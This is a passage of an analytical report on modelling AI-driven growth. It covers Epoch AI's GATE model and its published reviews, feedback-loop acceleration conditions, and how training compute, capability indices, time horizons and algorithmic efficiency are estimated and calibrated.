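An imaginary social planner makes all the decisions. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training and running AI. The planner tries to maximize the benefit people get from consumption over time, discounted at 5% a year. To find the best plan, the program simulates 160 years, adjusts the yearly choices to improve the total, and repeats until further changes stop helping. In the default version, the planner knows from the beginning how much compute full automation requires.

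Without some friction the planner would buy an enormous amount of compute at once. GATE therefore makes each chip more expensive the faster the stock expands. Write *x* for the new compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, and *s* for the money spent, as a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at ordinary prices. The relation is then

s = [(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a)

where *a* is a timescale in years and χ controls how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI sets *a* to 2 years and χ to 4 for compute. For ordinary capital they are 1 and 2. The table shows what a given amount of spending buys at these settings, before depreciation.

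| Spending (multiple of the stock's value) | Ordinary capital added (fraction of stock) | Compute added (fraction of stock) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 13 | 2.2 |

Spending the full value of the compute stock in a year buys new compute equal to only 37% of the stock, and most of that replaces worn-out chips. At very high levels of spending, a hundredfold increase buys only slightly more than three times as much new compute. For ordinary capital, Epoch AI's parameter list gives the loss in the second row as about 70%, but under the formula about 73% of the spending survives.

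The two-year timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that AI chips have an unusually inelastic supply chain. It looks too steep for the recent past. If compute has grown 3.3-fold a year with 30% depreciation, the formula implies that buyers paid about 21 times the ordinary price for each unit. But Epoch AI bases its ordinary price on what buyers paid for the H100 while the stock was growing rapidly.

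### What GATE predicts, and what people spent

Epoch AI released the model and its first results in March 2025. In those results, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, roughly 50 times its level at the time. Even with modest returns to research, the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, or 6% to 60%. The investment produces little at first because the planner is paying for later automation.

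One of these outputs can be checked because it concerns the present. With default parameters, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI put actual investment in compute at about $200 billion in 2024. The four large companies spent $410 billion in 2025, or about 0.4% of world output using GATE's starting value of $110 trillion, and their plans for 2026 come to about 0.7%. Even if all of this money went to AI, the planner's figure would be nearly 50 times the 2025 amount and 28 times the 2026 plans. Counting other buyers would narrow the gap but leave most of it.

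GATE assumes a planner who is certain that compute will automate every task, and who counts benefits that a real company would have to share with its competitors and customers. Its prediction therefore doesn't show that companies are investing 28 times too little. In the default model, AI can also replace people in physical work without the robots this would require. Epoch AI calls the prediction unrealistic and names the missing robots as one cause. But GATE also leaves out advances in other technologies, which would make growth faster.

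Two optional parts of GATE make the planner more cautious. In one, the planner underestimates the value of research and never corrects this. In the other, the planner considers several possible curves relating compute to automation. The curves start identical, but some flatten before AI can do everything. The planner rules out each of these curves once AI passes the point where it would have flattened.

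The second option is more realistic than perfect foresight, but it can only delay investment. The true curve reaches full automation in every run, so results can exceed investors' expectations but never fall far short of them. Modelling an AI investment bust would require adding a true curve that flattens.

Epoch AI's documentation warns that the search for the best plan can go wrong for some parameters. A user who gets a surprising result should change the parameters slightly and see whether the result changes a lot, which would suggest a numerical error.

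### What the reviewers objected to

Epoch AI asked outside reviewers to comment on GATE and published their reviews. In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that GATE models how automation earns money, and how that money pays for chip factories, better than its predecessors did. But he thought it mishandled the hardest questions about AI takeoff, including how AI gets better at research as training grows and whether AI could speed up the building of factories. He thought its assumptions effectively ignored superhuman performance. He spent about three hours on the review, skipped or skimmed some sections, and said he was unsure whether he had understood some of the modelling choices.

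The equations support much of this. In GATE, the input to research is money. If AI became able to do research at a hundredth of the cost of people, a research budget would buy far more research, but the equation would not account for this. AI helps research only by raising output, part of which the planner can spend on research. GATE therefore models the investment loop in detail but the research loop only indirectly. The paper suggests lowering the elasticities to represent research that depends on scarce human researchers, but they would then stay low even after AI had automated the work.

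Greenblatt is also right about factories, since the timescale *a* stays at two years throughout a simulation, even after AI has automated everything. He also asked how software returns fall near their limits. The brake described above models this explicitly in the published paper, though the position of the limit is very uncertain. Epoch AI considers values from 50 to 100 million times the software efficiency of early 2025.

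Greenblatt also noted that GATE divides compute between training and running AI, with no share for research experiments, which he believes already use more compute than either. If he is right, GATE overstates how quickly new chips lead to larger training runs and leaves out the bottleneck that mattered most in the previous section.

The economist Ben Golub was more favourable in a review that Epoch AI published. He recommended GATE for an economics journal and praised its distinction between software, which improves all chips, and hardware, which improves only new ones. His main concern was that GATE uses a single constant to determine how human and AI labour complement each other. AI that does routine work may make experienced staff more valuable, but more capable AI may later manage or replace them. He thought such shifts could change even the model's qualitative predictions. The GATE paper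 acknowledges that the real patterns are probably richer and will change over time.

Golub also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other reasons why private investment differs from the planner's. GATE's optional correction for research spillovers covers one such reason, and it assumes that companies invest too little in research. Golub pointed out that they could instead invest too much, since they also ignore some of the risks their research creates for others.

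Golub disagreed outright only about the phrase "labour accumulation", because chips and ideas accumulate, while a digital worker is a program that someone can switch off. A footnote in the paper defends the phrase as a metaphor that keeps the model simple, and little in the mathematics depends on it. Golub's question about running costs is more substantive. GATE treats larger models as cheaper to use on hard tasks. In its formula, a model trained with a tenth of the compute a task requires needs 100 times the computation to do it. Developers usually charge the most per unit of text for their largest models, but this and GATE's assumption can both be true if a large model solves a problem in far fewer steps. Golub asked for evidence or an explicit argument for assumptions of this kind.

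### Several loops at once

In the previous section, whether progress accelerated depended on a single number, the elasticity of algorithmic progress to algorithmic efficiency. Once compute also responds to progress, the condition for acceleration has to consider algorithmic efficiency and compute together. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek derived the general condition in 2026 for innovation networks, in which progress in one technology affects the pace of progress in others.

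The method represents the feedbacks as a matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is how much faster, in percent, stock *i* accumulates when stock *j* is 1% larger. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a combination of changes that keeps its proportions. The dominant eigenvalue belongs to the combination that eventually prevails, and growth accelerates when this eigenvalue exceeds one.

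Take two stocks, algorithms and compute, with made-up elasticities:

| | 1% more algorithmic efficiency | 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve faster by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Compute accumulates faster by | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Neither stock could sustain acceleration by itself, since 0.8 and 0.6 are both below one. The eigenvalues solve (0.8 − λ)(0.6 − λ) − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0, where λ now stands for an eigenvalue, and the larger solution is about 1.06. If algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and compute by 0.87%, algorithms improve 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.87 = 1.06% faster and compute accumulates 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.92% faster. The percentage increase in each flow is 1.06 times the percentage increase in its stock, so both growth rates go up.

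There is a simpler test for two stocks that each fall short of one. Growth accelerates when the product of the two cross-effects exceeds the product of the two shortfalls. Here the product of the cross-effects is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the product of the shortfalls is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the effect of compute on algorithms were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the two products would be equal and growth would settle at a constant rate. A modeller who studied the software and hardware loops separately would find that both fade and might miss that growth accelerates when they are combined.

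Cunningham and colleagues apply the result to AI and obtain a sum of three terms. The first comes from the research loop. The second comes from output spent on training compute and data, which raise capability directly, and the third from output spent on research compute. Growth accelerates if the sum exceeds one, provided that the algorithms' effect on themselves and the second term are each below one.

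An example with invented numbers shows how the investment loop can raise the total above the threshold of one. If β and the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency are both 0.5, and algorithms improve 0.8% faster for each 1% increase in capability, the first term is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, which is below the threshold. Suppose also that 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%, with no effect from data, and that 1% more research compute makes algorithms improve 0.4% faster. If *y* is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more capability, the second and third terms are 0.5*y* and 0.4*y*. The total exceeds one when *y* is above about 0.22.

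The value of *y* could differ greatly between one company's revenue and a country's GDP. A company with a better model can double its revenue in a year by taking customers from competitors, without raising the industry's total revenue, so an estimate from one company's accounts would overstate the feedback for the industry. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calibration, partly because they expect the larger loops to be slower.

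A simulation of automated research by Davidson and his co-authors reaches a singularity within six years. The timing of such a singularity depends on how far the eigenvalue is above one and how fast growth starts. In the two-stock example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 4% less time than the last, so if the first takes a year, growth diverges after about 24 years. It would diverge after about six years if the first doubling took three months, or if it took a year and the eigenvalue were about 1.26. A forecaster should not take the six years literally, because a singularity also requires, as in the previous section, that technology has no ceiling and that gains feed back without a minimum delay.

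### Spending ahead of revenue

Cunningham and colleagues link output to compute by assuming that investment rises in proportion to output, as it does in textbook growth models with a constant saving rate. AI investment has grown much faster than output. World output grows by about 3% a year, while the four large companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in 2026. Nearly all of that planned increase comes from a larger share of output going to this kind of investment.

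Expectations play a large part in the rise. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, roughly 20 times the highest reported figure for its annual revenue. Investors who pay that much are responding to what they think later models will earn.

A modeller who assumes a constant investment share and fits the model to the years of rapid spending will have to attribute the growth to something other than a rising share, probably to a very strong effect of capability on output. The model will then forecast that the boom continues by itself. But if the growth came from investors becoming more optimistic, it will stop when their optimism stops rising, even if AI keeps improving. A more careful model would treat expectations as a separate stock that rises and falls with the evidence. None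 of the models here does this fully, although Davidson's wake-up and GATE's uncertain planner are steps towards it.

### Delays and shortages

GATE represents the difficulty of building factories as a cost, so a planner with enough money can still have the compute within the year. If the model had a real delay instead, extra spending could not make the compute arrive sooner. Suppose that each unit of installed compute earns enough to buy one new unit a year. If the new compute arrived immediately, the stock would double about every 8 months. If it arrives two years after payment, the growth rate *g* has to satisfy g = e^(−2g), which gives about 0.43 a year and a doubling time of nearly 20 months. Even if each unit could buy ten times as much new compute, *g* would rise only to about 1.1.

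Spending ahead of revenue partly offsets this, since factories ordered today for expected demand will be ready when it arrives. But if demand falls short, two years' worth of orders are already on the way. Forrester's factories swung between overtime and layoffs for a similar reason, and models with a smooth adjustment cost cannot reproduce such swings.

Money also buys less compute when one component is scarce. A working data centre needs processors, memory chips and electricity in roughly fixed proportions. If the supply of processors grows by 100% in a year but the supply of memory grows by 40%, usable compute can grow by little more than 40%, and the extra money mostly raises the price of memory. GATE combines all such shortages in one cost curve, though Epoch AI would like to model some constraints explicitly, including electricity and advanced chip manufacturing. The physical limit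 GATE includes is the heat that computers give off. At the default setting, this limit allows about 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, twenty billion times the compute available for running AI at the start of the simulation. A shortage of power stations or grid connections would stop growth long before compute reached the heat limit.

World output also limits investment. If capital spending by the four companies grew by 77% every year from its planned 2026 level while the world economy grew by 3%, it would reach a tenth of world output in about five years and all of it in a little over nine. Spending can therefore grow at this pace for only a few years before its share of world output has to level off. After that, spending on compute can grow only as fast as the economy, and the growth of compute depends on cheaper chips and on whether AI has made the economy grow much faster by then.

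## Assembling the historical series

A modeller needs historical data on the quantities in the equations to replace the invented elasticities of the last two sections with measured ones. Revenue and capital spending appeared in the previous section. The technical series are training compute, research staff, experiment compute, capability and algorithmic efficiency. Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the growth in capability that training compute does not explain. This section covers it last because errors in the other series affect the estimate.

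### Training compute

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Epoch AI can calculate a model's training compute in two ways. If the developer has published the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the amount of training text, the usual rule is six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or short piece of text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Otherwise, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of that speed they probably achieved.

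The growth rate of compute depends on which models the series includes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use 4.1-fold a year for notable models and point out that compute grows faster for the best-performing models at each date. These differences compound, so over five years fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and fivefold growth by about 3,100.

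The main error comes from missing disclosures. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce, and they found little on compute for post-training, when developers refine a model after its initial training on text. If post-training has become a large part of total training compute, a series that counts only the initial stage understates recent growth.

### Research staff and experiment compute

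Epoch AI estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. An earlier study by Whitfill and Wu found similar growth at OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. But *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites Epoch AI data in which OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, threefold growth is more than twice as fast as 1.6-fold growth, so the choice of growth rate strongly affects any estimate that uses it.

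These headcount figures also include salespeople, lawyers and everyone else on the payroll. If a company grows from 1,000 to 2,500 employees in a year, and from 300 to 500 researchers, its headcount has grown 2.5-fold but its research staff only 1.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately.

There is no proper time series for experiment compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Other researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies. To estimate how fast experiment compute grows, Cunningham and colleagues use the 3.3-fold annual increase in the world's AI chips. This is reasonable only if experiments use a constant share of those chips. If that share fell from 30% to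 25% in a year because a larger share went to serving customers, experiment compute would grow 2.75-fold instead.

Whitfill and colleagues built a longer series for OpenAI alone, covering experiments and training together from 2018 to 2025. They took spending figures from the company's non-profit tax filings and from Epoch AI. To convert dollars to FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them.

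There is even less data on the compute used to run AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, a modeller cannot tell whether it rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

### Capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark makes a poor capability series because early models score near zero on it and later ones score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, so that

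score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%. A computer program then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests.

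The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a rise from 150 to 165 does not mean that capability grew by 10%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define capability as the exponential of the ECI, which makes each added point the same proportional gain.

Using data dated 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leading models without this ability improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The first trend is fitted to 13 models and the second to 10. Early scores are particularly uncertain. The 90% interval for the original GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, a range equal to a year and a half of progress at the slower rate.

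The ECI also shares the faults of its benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. Because the ECI is a single number, it also hides specialization. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one involving images, than their overall scores predicted. In a feedback model, coding ability affects research much more than the ability to recognize a place in a photograph, so the ECI could misjudge the capability that drives the feedback.

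Cunningham and colleagues relate the ECI to training compute by fitting a line across models. The slope is about 6.5 points per e-fold (a 2.718-fold increase in compute), which equals 4.5 points per doubling or 15 per tenfold increase. However, models with more compute also tend to be newer and to have better algorithms, so the estimated effect of compute from a simple line across models can include gains that came from algorithms.

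Ho, Denain and colleagues instead compare models of different sizes within one family, which share the same algorithms and data. Epoch AI's current scores allow a rough version of this check. Meta's largest Llama 2 model used about ten times the compute of the smallest and scores 15.2 points higher, or 6.6 points per e-fold. For Llama 3.1, the largest model used about 50 times the compute and scores 13.6 points higher, or 3.5 points per e-fold. The figure of 6.5 is therefore near the top of the range from these two families.

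### Capability as a time horizon

METR's time horizon has more natural units. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed. The model's horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, although the model may finish them in minutes.

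The time horizon METR measures for AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A 20% cut is small for a quantity that doubles several times a year, but it affects growth rates more when they are measured over short periods. In the January table, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which is a doubling every 113 days. If the correction lowered only the later value, by the full 20%, the doubling time would become about 130 days. A modeller who combines values from before and after March could mistake the correction for a slowdown.

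METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it lists Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". When a model succeeds at nearly every task, few tasks are left for estimating where its success rate falls to 50%. Entering 16 hours as an exact value would make progress appear to level off just as the test ran out of difficult tasks. A statistical method for censored data avoids this error by treating the figure as a lower bound.

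The two capability measures agree fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A modeller could use this relation to fill gaps in the horizon series, but the filled-in values would not provide an independent check on the ECI.

### Algorithmic efficiency as a residual

Economists measure productivity as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. The residual method for AI works the same way. If capability depends only on effective compute, then

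growth of *A* = (growth of the ECI) / (points per e-fold) − growth of training compute

where growth of *A* and of compute means the annual change in their natural logarithms. Suppose the ECI rises by 14 points a year and each e-fold of effective compute adds 5 points. Effective compute must then grow by 2.8 e-folds a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it supplies 1.5 of these e-folds, and the remaining 1.3 imply that algorithms become about 3.7 times as efficient each year.

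The table repeats this calculation with other plausible inputs. Each entry is the implied annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

| ECI points per e-fold | Compute grows 3-fold a year | Compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Compute grows 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The estimates differ by a factor of eight even though every cell uses the same capability data. Underestimating either compute growth or how much compute helps makes algorithmic progress look faster. The residual attributed to algorithms also includes anything else that raises scores, such as better data, post-training compute missing from the records, and longer reasoning before each answer. Reasoning is a real algorithmic advance, but part of its benefit comes from using more compute each time the model runs, which a training-compute series leaves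 out.

The method can even give an absurd result. Scores for the models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year. With a slope of 6.5 points per e-fold of compute and 4.5-fold annual compute growth, that rise implies that algorithms lost nearly half their efficiency every year. Either those models' compute grew more slowly than the general trend, or the slope is too high. A slope of 3.5 implies that efficiency improved about 1.2-fold a year.

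### The estimates side by side

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most widely used estimate. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months, which is roughly a threefold improvement a year. Ho and colleagues used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of predicting text. They fitted scaling laws, which relate performance to model size and data, and added terms for improvement over time. The estimate covers only pretraining, the initial training on text.

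Whitfill and colleagues include post-training by using METR's time horizon in place of a text-prediction score. Within the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, they found that 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. For the horizon to double every seven months, effective compute must therefore grow by about 2.6 e-folds a year. Subtracting compute growth leaves about 1.27 e-folds of algorithmic progress, or 3.5-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, and they warn against relying too much on a slope from two families.

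Ho, Denain and colleagues applied the residual method to their capability scores and estimated a sixfold gain a year, with a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. The Llama 2 slope gives fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 slope gives twentyfold. They could not explain the difference but are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. Cunningham and colleagues also quote a tenfold estimate for all stages of training, taken from Anson Ho's 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

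*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year. MIRI, an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, fitted a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The estimate measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Matching a level may be easier than reaching it first, because a follower can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers. Commenters on the forum LessWrong also noted that the analysis excludes proprietary models whose training compute is poorly known.

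| Estimate | Annual improvement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, as Cunningham and colleagues report them | 1.5-fold at small scale, 2.5-fold at frontier scale | Pretraining experiments and extrapolation, 2012–2023 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | About 3-fold | Pretraining, text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | All stages, time horizon, 2019–2025 |
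| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | All stages, combined benchmarks |
| Anson Ho's 2026 essay | 10-fold | All stages |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | All stages, catching up, 2023–2025 |

A modeller should not average these figures, because they measure different things. Estimates that include post-training and recent years tend to be higher, which could reflect faster progress, a broader definition or poorer data on compute. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three similar estimates: the 8-month halving time, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold estimate based on falling prices. But the price of using a model mainly reflects the cost of running it, so the third estimate is weak evidence about the compute needed for training.

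### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the residual estimates rely on the assumption behind effective compute, that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training their own models. They began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

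Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the gain from replacing LSTMs, the leading language networks before 2017, with Transformers. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for better data and other improvements they had not tested, but could still explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year.

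They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. At a stricter accuracy target, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer, and the gap widened with scale. Extrapolating this trend to a large 2023 training run suggests that switching to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. Developers following a 2020 scaling law would have trained models that were too large on too little text, until DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the balance in 2022. At the 2023 scale, this correction reduces the compute needed by another factor of 3.7.

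With the smaller improvements, the total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Such gains make the formula "effective compute = *A* × compute" unreliable because *A* no longer has a single value. Suppose the prediction error falls in proportion to compute^(−0.08) under an old method and compute^(−0.10) under a new one, with equal errors at one unit of compute. The new method needs T^0.8 units of compute to match the old one at *T* units, a saving by a factor of T^0.2. A thousandfold increase in *T* makes the saving four times as large. If developers increase compute 4.5-fold a year, the measured saving grows by 35% a year even if methods don't improve further.

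The result also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, which amounts to no annual progress.

This causes the most trouble in scenarios with fixed compute, including the software-only explosions described earlier in this report. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme formula, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If this formula held, a model calibrated on years of growing compute would predict continued gains after capability had stopped rising.

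They also explain why such a halt might not happen. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because they were planning large ones. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers could look for methods that work well at a fixed scale. The historical data cannot show how many such methods exist.

The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the figure of 352 comes from extrapolating far beyond the tested range. The figure is also sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs, which might scale better with more careful tuning. The work covers innovations only through 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach's later essay, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at fixed data and model size at about 1.6-fold a year, close to the small-scale figure above.

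### What becomes thin after 2024

Capability data are still plentiful in 2026, with ECI scores for dozens of models, although the time-horizon measure reaches its ceiling that year. The input data get worse just as capability growth speeds up. Training compute is uncertain for models from 2024 onward, the best-known estimate of algorithmic efficiency uses data that end in 2023, and the main evidence on the experiment share covers a single year.

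A modeller who fills the gap by extending the old compute trend assumes that compute did not cause the rise from 6 to 14 ECI points a year. At 5 points per e-fold, that rise would then increase the implied annual improvement in algorithms fivefold. Some of this increase is probably real, since reasoning models were new. But if laboratories also increased post-training compute faster than the old trend, the model would attribute the gains from the extra compute to better algorithms, and the modeller could mistake them for evidence that AI had begun to speed up research.

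Mixing periods causes a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues combine algorithmic progress from 2012–2023 with staff growth from 2022–2025 and recent growth in chips. That is defensible if the rates were steady throughout, but at least one of them seems to have changed, based on the ECI. A modeller can instead treat compute after 2024 as unknown and run the calibration over a wide range of values, which gives wide parameter ranges that reflect the uncertainty. Ending the calibration in 2024 gives cleaner data but leaves out nearly all of the period of reasoning models and coding agents, when AI's effect on its own development should be easiest to see.

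## Estimating the return to research effort

A modeller can use these series to estimate the return to research, which is λ/β in the Jones equation. Most conclusions about a software-only loop depend on whether this number is above or below one.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, shows how much the outcome depends on the return. Suppose that software takes a month to double just after AI takes over the research. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If nothing intervened, the level of software would become infinite in less than three months. The range of published estimates includes both values.

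### Dividing two growth rates

The quickest estimate needs only two growth rates. In the Jones equation, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate g_A = R^λ / A^β. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

rate of change of log g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Along a balanced growth path, log g_A does not change. Setting its rate of change to zero and rearranging gives

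λ/β = g_A / g_R

Both growth rates are annual changes in natural logarithms, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. The table shows the return for other growth rates from the previous section.

| Annual growth in efficiency | Effort grows 2-fold | Effort grows 3-fold | Effort grows 4-fold |
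|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

If research effort triples each year, published estimates of algorithmic progress imply a return between 0.37 and 2.1. Raising the estimate from 2.5-fold to 3-fold progress a year moves the return from below the threshold to exactly on it. The lowest row of results uses the estimate for small-scale training, which may be the most relevant for a loop with fixed compute, because gains that appear only in ever larger training runs are unavailable there.

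The ratio is exact only while growth is steady. Otherwise the return has an extra term:

λ/β = g_A / g_R + (rate of change of log g_A) / (β · g_R)

When algorithmic progress is speeding up, this term is positive and the simple ratio is too low. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so that the true return is 1, and efficiency and effort have been tripling yearly. If effort suddenly starts growing tenfold a year, the ratio drops to 0.48 because efficiency is still only tripling. It recovers to 0.74 after one year and 0.90 after two. If λ and β are both 0.1, the true return is still 1, but the ratio reaches only 0.59 after two years. A modeller can't just add the missing term, because it contains β, which is unknown. This is a practical problem in 2026 because research effort may be growing much faster than before at laboratories that have begun to use large amounts of compute for AI coding.

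The opposite error occurs when effort stops growing. If a field's staff has stayed the same size for twenty years, g_R is zero and the ratio is infinite, even if its algorithms are improving more and more slowly. Forethought avoids this by defining the return in terms of cumulative research effort, which keeps rising as long as anyone is working.

### Ideas get harder to find in other industries

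Economists have longer data series for other technologies. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but keeping that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of a large sample of companies. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

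These findings are strong evidence that β is positive, but they do not show that the return to research is below one. Chip density grew by about 35% a year. Since that rate was steady, research effort must have grown about as fast as research productivity fell, or 6.8% a year. Dividing 35% by 6.8% gives a return of about 5. For the whole economy, the calculation earlier in this report gives about 0.3. Research productivity fell sharply in both cases, even though the return was above one for chips and below one for the whole economy.

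The size of the return also depends on the units. If a modeller measured chip progress by the square of density, progress would be twice as fast for the same research, and the return would double to 10. For a software-only loop, progress has to be measured in research capacity, which is the amount of research AI can do on a fixed set of chips. A return measured for crop yields or chip density therefore does not transfer to that loop, even if the Jones equation describes all three.

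Bloom and colleagues considered many more technologies than they could use, because they often could not match the progress to the research that caused it. For example, the price of light has a good historical series, but it fell because of better electric generators as well as fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to count all the relevant researchers.

### Estimates for software

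Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey methods that improve on the simple ratio in *Estimating Idea Production*. The Jones equation has three unknowns, λ, β and a constant, so a modeller needs efficiency at four or more dates to estimate them. With plenty of data, the best method is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. With little data, they recommend Bayesian estimation, which starts with a prior (a range of values judged plausible in advance) and updates it using the data. The result depends heavily on the prior, but it shows how much uncertainty remains.

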